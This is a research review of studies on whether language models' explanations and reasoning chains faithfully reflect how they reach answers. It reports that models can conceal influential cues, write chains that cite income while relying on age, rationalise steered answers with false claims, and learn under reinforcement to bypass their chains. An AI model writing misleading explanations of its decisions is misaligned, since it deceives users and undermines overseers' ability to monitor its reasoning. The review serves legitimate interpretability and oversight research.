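| Inference | 15.3% → 22.3% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 18.0% → 28.3% |
| Checking claims | 1.3% → 11.3% | 16.3% → 14.0% | 12.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical profession | 36.9% → 16.1% | 28.8% → 18.8% | 4.5% → 0.9% |

After fine-tuning, gradient times input beat the prompted lists in all nine combinations of model and task. On the inference task, the lists from Llama 3 and Mistral did worse than random words. Some of this gap may come from models not following instructions, because a model that listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, had less of its input masked.

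Before fine-tuning, the advantage was less clear on medical professions, the one task the models could already do well. Llama 3's own lists beat gradient times input there, but Mistral's and Llama 2's did not. Fine-tuning then lowered the scores of both kinds of explanation for all three models. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use more clues, so masking a few words was less likely to change the answer.

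Fine-tuning had a more consistent effect on plausibility. The words selected using gradient times input moved closer to those people had marked in eight of nine combinations, while the prompted lists improved in only four. Fine-tuning evidently changed which words the models used, but it did not reliably change which words they listed when prompted.

None of these models wrote a chain first, but nearly constant answers would also be a problem in a study of chains. If a chain helped a model stop giving everything the same label, the test would start to detect differences it had previously missed, and the explanations would look more faithful.

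### One reasoning sequence for both outputs

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tried to bring answers and explanations together by design. Their models first write a short reasoning sequence. The answer and the explanation are then two separate continuations of it:

answer = LLM(conversation + reasoning + the command "ANSWER")

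explanation = LLM(conversation + reasoning + the command "EXPLAIN")

Neither continuation includes the other, so the model can't write an explanation to fit an answer it has already given.

In one task, the models learned to imitate a decision tree for mortgage applications. The reasoning sequence for one application was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits recorded the results of comparisons, such as whether the loan was more than 79% of the property's value, and the last recorded the decision to issue the mortgage. The answer stated the decision, and the explanation described each comparison in a sentence. In two other tasks, which used numbers instead of text, the models learned to imitate a logistic regression and a random decision tree seven levels deep.

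The researchers fine-tuned five models on 2,000 inputs per task and tested them on 200. They counted an answer and an explanation as agreeing if both ended in the same decision. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, without and with the reasoning sequence:

| Task | Answers correct | Explanations correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.0% → 89.0% | 99.0% → 87.5% | 63.0% → 96.5% |
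| Decision tree | 47.5% → 74.5% | 98.5% → 74.5% | 48.0% → 100% |
| Mortgages | 84.0% → 98.5% | 93.5% → 98.5% | 82.5% → 100% |

With reasoning, the model's answers and explanations agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict. On the decision tree without reasoning, the answers were guesses and the explanations were nearly always right. If their errors were independent, they would agree 47.6% of the time, close to the actual 48.0%. With reasoning, each was right 74.5% of the time, so independent errors would produce agreement in 62% of cases. They agreed in every case, so they were wrong on the same inputs.

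The explanations also contained the same intermediate mistakes as the reasoning sequences. For Llama 3 on the decision tree, the reasoning sequences got 99.5% of first decisions right but only 74.5% of seventh decisions. The explanations matched the reasoning sequence on every decision, so their accuracy was the same at each level.

To test whether the models were copying, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped decisions in Llama 3's reasoning sequences, including some of the final ones. Almost all the changes carried over into the explanations and answers, which is good evidence that both depended on the sequence's contents.

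### Why copying may not make an explanation faithful

The answer could depend on just the last digit of the sequence. If we flipped only the first digit of the mortgage sequence "1,0,0,0,1", the explanation would probably include the false claim that the loan is *not* more than 79% of the property's value, when in this application it was 92%. But the model could copy the final 1 and still issue the mortgage.

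The answer and explanation would then count as agreeing because both end in the same decision, even though the first comparison no longer affected the answer. Cahlik and colleagues don't separate flips of intermediate decisions from flips of final ones. Flipping only the intermediate decisions, then letting the model finish the sequence, would show whether the model uses them to reach its final decision.

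Copying also doesn't explain how the model wrote the sequence. The model may have learned that a certain combination of income and age usually goes with a 1 in the third position. The explanation would then be faithful to the sequence, but it would describe a threshold comparison that the model never made.

The accuracy of the decision-tree explanations fell from 98.5% to 74.5% with the reasoning sequence, but explanations that repeat the model's mistakes may well be more faithful. Without the sequence, the model described the correct path through the tree but answered no better than chance, so the description can't have been an account of how it reached its answer.

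Cahlik and colleagues' measure compares decisions. They did not compute attributions, so they could not compare the input words behind those decisions, as CC-SHAP does. Applying CC-SHAP to these models would be informative, though it would need to trace the input words' contributions through the reasoning sequence.

### Training explanations to match attributions

Another approach is to compute an attribution first and use it to train the model to give better explanations. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each input, then built explanations around it. Some explanations named the word, some repeated the sentence with the word redacted, and some replaced the word to change the model's prediction. They trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13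 billion parameters on 50,000 of these explanations at a time. They then tested the models by changing each input as the model's explanation indicated and checking whether the prediction changed.

Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the smaller model named the most important word in a social media post, for example, redacting that word changed its prediction 12.0% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Training on correct labels had little effect on this score.

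A score of 30.0% is better than it looks, because the explanations the researchers built for that model and task scored only 34.2%. Their score was low because often no single word could be redacted to change the prediction. With two possible labels, if redacting the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, redacting any other single word won't either.

The test strongly favours this kind of training, since both involve redacting a word and checking the prediction. But some gains carried over to tests of a different form, with models trained to name the important word also becoming better at rewriting a sentence to change the prediction. After training on sentiment, the larger model's score for naming important words rose by 7.2 percentage points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news topics.

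Both of Doi and colleagues' models became much less accurate at sorting news headlines by topic after learning to name the important words in them, although the paper reports no significant loss of accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2%, and the larger model's fell from 81.5% to 59.7%.

This method is hard to extend to chains. Doi and colleagues point out that each step in a faithful chain has to influence the later steps as well as the prediction, which makes it much harder to construct a good example for the model to learn from.

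Admoni and colleagues had the model write five explanations of each answer, ranked them by how well their attributions matched the answer's, and trained the model to prefer the best match to the worst. This improved the match, including on other sets of questions, without lowering accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data worked less well.

However, the improvement did not carry over from one attribution method to another. If the training had made the explanations more faithful, both methods should have shown some improvement. The models may instead have learned to produce explanations that score well under the method used to rank the examples. Evaluations of such training should therefore use a different attribution method, or count how often the explanation predicts the effect of changing the input.

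*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) applies attributions to reasoning chains. It starts from a problem in preference optimization, which trains a language model to produce responses that score well with a second model, called a reward model. The reward model scores how good the answer is and how appropriate the explanation is, but it can't check whether the explanation describes how the language model decided.

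If a model gets the best answer by relying on something it shouldn't, such as an applicant's age, it can earn a high reward by using age but writing a chain that cites only income. Ferreira and colleagues show that preference optimization can make chains less faithful in this way.

Their solution is to give the reward model a causal attribution of the prediction along with the response. In the age example, the attribution would show that age affected the answer, and the reward model could penalize the chain for leaving it out. In controlled experiments, this made the language model less likely to write misleading explanations. The method uses the attribution to correct the chain, which is the reverse of the usual hope that a chain will improve attributions. Its effectiveness is therefore limited by the quality of the attribution.

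### More reasoning effort

Some models let users choose how much they reason before they answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this setting to test whether more reasoning leads to more faithful explanations. Its measure is how much an explanation helps another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions, for example about a patient whose description differs in one or two details:

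normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is about 35% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

More reasoning effort made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do slightly better as effort rose across four settings, from no reasoning to high, and the highest setting was significantly better than none. For GPT-5.2, the differences were within the margin of error. Across eight proprietary models, explanations that followed longer reasoning were slightly less helpful (correlations between −0.02 and −0.06), though harder questions may have caused both the longer reasoning and the less helpful explanations.

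If reasoning gave a model special insight into its own decisions, the advantage of its explanations over those of other models should also grow as it reasons more. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better at every level of reasoning effort, but their advantage did not grow steadily. For GPT-5.2, it was 8.9 percentage points with no reasoning and 5.7 with high effort.

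The researchers could read the full chains of the Qwen 3 models, and these helped predict the models' answers less well than the explanations the models wrote for users. Length may be part of the reason, as the chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135. Another possible reason is that the prompt asked for the important factors only in the explanation.

These results concern predictability, not attributions. An explanation could help an observer predict a model's answers and still have a low CC-SHAP score, because different input words drove the answer and the explanation. It could also score high but be too vague to help anyone predict the model's answers. To find out whether more reasoning improves the match with attributions, researchers would need to compute CC-SHAP at each level of effort. That would be easier with open models, because CC-SHAP requires many runs and token probabilities,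 which companies often don't provide.

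## Does the answer depend on the chain, and does fine-tuning strengthen the link?

How much a model's answer depends on its chain varies widely between models and tasks. Fine-tuning on reasoning chains seems to strengthen the dependence, while fine-tuning on answers alone can weaken it. Even strong dependence shows only causal faithfulness, meaning that the chain influences the answer, and the chain can still omit the deciding factor.

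### Four ways to alter a chain

Most tests of whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning chain come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They altered chains written by a chat model with 175 billion parameters and checked whether its answers to multiple-choice questions changed. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%.

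- **Truncation.** The researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the model probably wrote the rest after settling on it.
- **Inserted mistakes.** Another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. When 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, so it wasn't ignoring the chain.
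- **Paraphrase.** A model reworded the beginning of the chain. If accuracy holds up, the original wording probably didn't contain hidden information that the model needed.
- **Filler.** Strings of dots replaced the chain. If dots helped as much as reasoning, the benefit would come from extra computation rather than from the written steps.

Each test can provide evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, but none can show that a chain is faithful. The tests can also miss cases where the answer does depend on the chain. According to the paper, the model chose 4.67% because it was the option closest to 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

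The table shows results for five of the eight tasks. The first two columns summarize how often altering the chain changed the answer, on a scale where 0 means never.

| Task | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
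| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended most on its chains in tasks where it did badly without them, whether or not the chains improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, the chains often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks. But Bentham and colleagues showed that the rate of changed answers is a poor way to compare the faithfulness of different models.

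Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy, and filler didn't improve it. But filler does help some newer models. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler text raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without a chain. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 can reason through several steps over meaningless dots. When the researchers transplanted the models' stored internal values at the dots from one example to another, the outputs swapped too.

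A model might therefore use the token positions in a chain for computation that the chain's words don't describe. An attribution could then correctly give those tokens a lot of credit, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model had relied on their meaning.

### Separating the chain's effect from the question's

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the influence of the question and the chain separately. One of their questions asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The chain explains that one is a god of the sea and the other a god of fire, so the answer is no. GPT-4 then produced a version about Neptune, another sea god, with a chain that leads to yes. Swapping one part at a time gives two measures:

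indirect effect = accuracy(Vulcan question, Vulcan chain) − accuracy(Vulcan question, Neptune chain)

direct effect = accuracy(Vulcan question, Vulcan chain) − accuracy(Neptune question, Vulcan chain)

A large indirect effect means the model relies on the chain, and a large direct effect means it relies on the question. Both effects can be large at once. On yes/no questions from the dataset StrategyQA, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had an indirect effect of 36.9 percentage points and a direct effect of 35.7.

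A small indirect effect can reflect good judgement. On school mathematics, the effect was 56.3 points for ChatGPT but only 21.0 for GPT-4, which often treated the swapped chain as wrong and then wrote correct steps. In those cases, its answer may well have depended on the new steps.

The evidence on fine-tuning comes from T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. On StrategyQA, the indirect effect was 19.4 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 32.2 after training with chains. On QuaRel, another reasoning dataset, it rose from 19.4 to 29.2. As in the compliance study, different models wrote the chain and gave the answer. One learned to write chains, and the other learned to answer from them.

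Some of the increase may come from copying. Paul and colleagues note that the chains used for training often contained the answer, so the second model learned to repeat it. Their method, FRODO, also trains a model to give the wrong answer when the chain supports that answer. This raised the indirect effect on StrategyQA to 39.9, which is expected because the training is so similar to the test.

### When fine-tuning weakens the link

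In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) seem to have found the opposite, that fine-tuning makes chains less faithful on average, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Paul and colleagues | Lobo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | T5-3B | Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Training data | Chains and answers | Answers only, except for school mathematics |
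| Chain in the test | Written by GPT-4 to support another answer | The model's own, shortened, reworded or partly replaced with filler |
| Measure | Fall in accuracy | Share of answers that stay the same |
| Result | More dependence on the chain | Less for Llama 3, little change for the GPT models |

The two studies' results are compatible, since both suggest that models depend more on chains after training that includes them. In Lobo and colleagues' study, faithfulness fell mainly when Llama 3 learned to answer medical or common-sense questions without writing any steps. The versions trained on mathematics data, which included reasoning, were less likely to write unfaithful chains.

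Fine-tuning on answers also damaged the chains. In one example, a patient has a painful eye and blurred vision. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's chain discussed the patient's job and contact lenses, described a photograph the model had no access to, and concluded that the cause was herpes simplex, but the model then chose the option for herpes zoster. After fine-tuning, the chain repeated step after step that the patient had eye trouble needing immediate attention. Cutting such a chain short removes no information, so we shouldn't expect the answer to change.

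The choice of test matters too, because a model can follow a misleading chain even if it doesn't need a chain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran both kinds of test on five small chat models and four tasks. Replacing the chain with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But when the models had to spot anachronisms, a chain that supported the wrong answer changed more than half of each model's answers.

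Lobo and colleagues test whether a model depends on its chain by shortening the chain, while Paul and colleagues swap it for another. A model fine-tuned on answers alone might therefore look independent of its chain in the first test but dependent on it in the second. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could fine-tune one model on the same questions with and without chains, then run both tests on each version.

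### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models learn from chains through distillation, which means fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's output. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with three instruction-tuned models and two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. They mostly used common-sense and analytical questions on which chains seldom improve accuracy.

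The distilled models changed their initial answer after writing a chain in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. When the reasoning models changed their answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to end up with the right one.

A model may consider an alternative and reject it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model wrote its chain to justify a decision it had already made. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. The probability usually stayed flat for instruction-tuned models, except on difficult science questions, and rose for distilled models, often sharply at the last step. QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning models, showed clear shifts in probability even when its answer stayed the same.

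The distilled models' dependence on their chains fits the idea that training on chains strengthens the link between chain and answer. However, these models started out less certain of the answer, perhaps because they had learned to answer only after long reasoning. Their immediate answers may therefore understate what they can work out without a chain.

Reinforcement learning may instead make models less faithful. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own chain, then let the model continue. They counted a response as faithful if the model explained any change of position between its reasoning and its answer, and if the planted reasoning changed the model's reasoning or answer. Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of responses failed, mostly because the model changed position without explaining it. Comparisons within model families suggest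 that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning can reduce faithfulness without reducing accuracy.

The standard is debatable because a model still fails the second condition if it identifies the planted flaw and returns to its original answer. GPT-4 had a low indirect effect in mathematics for much the same reason.

Jia and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a model on arithmetic problems with a hint in the prompt, then changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the chain. As ordinary reinforcement learning continued, the answer came to depend more on the hint in the prompt relative to the one in the chain, so the model was learning to bypass its chain. Three modified versions of the training moved the hint's influence back onto the chain.

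*CASE* (2026) uses fine-tuning for the same purpose. Its training examples include altered chains, misleading instructions and missing instructions, so that the model learns to base its answer on the chain. This makes the answer depend more on the chain, but the chain may still not show what led the model to write it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) focus on the chain's content instead, rewarding chains that help another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. This made chains more informative about cues that persuade the model to choose an answer, but not about cues that dissuade it from one.

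### Answers that settle before the chain ends

Several studies from 2026 found signs that a model's answer is set before the model finishes its chain, or even before it starts. Cox and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's answer from its internal values just before the model began to reason. The probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two possible answers) exceeded 0.9 on most tasks but was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where chains helped accuracy most.

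Steering the models' activations towards the opposite answer often changed their answers, and did so more often than steering in a random direction. Some models then generated false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for reasoning models that decide whether to use a tool. Probes of a model's internal values could sometimes detect this decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Changing those values reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain often justified the new decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds that answers to the general-knowledge questions in MMLU become readable long before the chain reveals them, but that the reasoning tends to contribute more on harder tasks.

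Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model settles on its answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, asked the model for an answer and recorded its confidence. They defined the boundary as the sentence that raised confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer emerged suddenly.

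On average, Gemma 4 26B reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its chain, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the chains often still contained expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, but the models' confidence stayed high. These figures apply only to problems where the chain made a large difference, because the researchers excluded any that the model could already solve without one. Much of a chain may therefore be unnecessary even when the model needs one to solve the problem.

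To test this further, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for difficult mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%, respectively.

Leaving out the later steps seldom changes the answer, but changing half of the later numbers altered it in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later steps have little or no influence is therefore too strong. The comparison between early and late changes is also not quite equal, because the model saw the whole chain when the changes came late but only the part up to the boundary when they came early.

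A probe may also detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers, just before it mentioned a wrong one. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer from the same internal values, was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

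This wasn't true for Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a different kind of probe, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The problem mainly affects probes applied partway through a chain, where candidates' names are about to appear. It doesn't affect where Scalena and colleagues placed their boundary, because they based it on the answers models gave to shortened chains.

### Do chains mention what changed the answer?

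Researchers can test whether a chain reports an important influence by adding one to the prompt. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to MMLU questions. They kept the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, then had another language model judge whether the chain acknowledged the cue's effect; merely repeating the professor's opinion didn't count.

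DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same base that hadn't received the reasoning training. The other two reasoning models, from the Qwen and Gemini families, did so in 47% and 68%. But the result depended heavily on the cue:

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
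| Black square beside an option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When a user asked "Are you sure?" after the first answer, every model's rate was close to zero. Chua and Evans suggest that the reasoning models did better because developers rewarded them mainly for correct answers. The reward models used to train chat models score the whole response and may give a lower score to one that admits a cue changed the answer. As an indirect test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to score chains that admitted the cue's influence and chains that hid it, and it preferred those that hid it.

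These rates measure what the chains report, not how much the chains influence the answer. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues used similar cues, some distilled models wrote chains that steadily raised the probability of the suggested answer without ever acknowledging the cue. Reasoning models sometimes acknowledged it, although their confidence in the suggested answer started high and hardly changed as they reasoned.

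### Is an omission unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't describe everything that a large network computes, so leaving out a cue doesn't make the rest of the chain false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small chat models, whose chains didn't mention the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer.

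Next, they replaced these supposedly unfaithful chains with "...". In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. Chains that omitted the hint could therefore still matter. To see whether the hint's influence passed through them, the researchers measured the probability pₕ of the hinted answer for each combination of question and chain:

direct effect = pₕ(hinted question, original chain) − pₕ(original question, original chain)

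indirect effect = pₕ(original question, chain written after the hint) − pₕ(original question, original chain)

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. So a chain can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

This is good evidence that such chains affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that they work as explanations, because a reader still wouldn't know about the professor. In many settings, the hint also had a substantial direct effect on the answer that bypassed the chain.

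The argument about incompleteness rests mainly on a measure called faithful@k. If a model writes n chains that end in the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k randomly chosen chains is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was the professor's opinion, the result was close to 0.9 with 16 chains. Zaman and Srivastava take this to mean that the model could often have mentioned the hint but left it out. The result stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and it hardly rose for hints in metadata or black squares.

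The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False reports can inflate faithful@k. If a judge wrongly reports a mention in 5% of chains, the chance of at least one false report among 16 chains is 56%. The flat results for the other hints suggest that false reports didn't inflate the score for every hint, but chains that discuss the professor without admitting any influence would be especially easy to misjudge.

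There is also the practical objection that someone who reads one chain isn't helped by the fact that the model might have mentioned the hint in another. The omission may not show that the chain is false, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which parts of the input decided the answer.

### How far can these tests be trusted?

An earlier study, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), checked whether the tests can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. The researchers told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that Rihanna is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only for the first copy, so a good test should give it a higher score for that copy.

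The table shows how often each test identified the faithful explanation, for Qwen 2.5 7B and then Gemma 2 9B. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table omits a fourth task, on analogies, because the researchers consider its results unreliable.

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Truncation | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
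| Inserted mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |

The Filler test was the best overall and the only one that reliably did better than guessing on multi-step questions, which are the closest to ordinary reasoning problems. CC-SHAP's scores are a reason to give less weight to the evidence that chat models' stated reasons match their attributions less well when the models reason first.

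These scores come from versions of the tests that measure how much the answer's probability changes, while most of the studies above count how often the answer itself changes. For Qwen, counting changed answers lowered the filler test's score on fact-checking from 0.83 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

That doesn't invalidate the counts. If a model changes 65% of its answers after writing a chain, the chain clearly has some effect. But we can learn little about whether a particular explanation is faithful from whether its answer changed. The benchmark is also artificial, since the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and supplied the altered facts in the prompt.

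### What dependence on the chain means for input attributions

An ordinary attribution for the answer misses any influence the input has through the reasoning chain. The more a model relies on its chain, the more important it is to trace this influence through the chain tokens.

If a model settles on its answer before it starts to reason, an attribution computed at that point may describe the decision better than one computed after the chain. By the end of the chain, the model may have restated its answer several times, and an explainer could credit those restatements even though removing them wouldn't change the answer. For chains that settle partway through, it might be better to explain the answer at the commitment boundary, but none of these studies tried this.

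Knowing that the answer depends on the chain isn't enough to identify which input words influenced the answer, because different parts of the input could lead to the same chain. A model might write that option D fits the evidence because the evidence supports D, or because the prompt says a professor recommended it. Removing the chain would change the answer in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to remove the professor's opinion from the prompt and let the model write a new chain. An attribution that predicts the result of that experiment would be useful when the chain doesn't mention the professor.

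Dependence on the chain also doesn't show that an explainer will be more accurate. Paul and colleagues' T5 model is the closest parallel to the explicit classifiers in the compliance study, because it also learned to predict from chains it hadn't written. If those classifiers also came to rely more on their chains, comprehensiveness could rise for that reason alone. Researchers could test whether the explainer also ranks the words more accurately by altering the chain and the evidence separately and comparing the effects with the explainer's scores.
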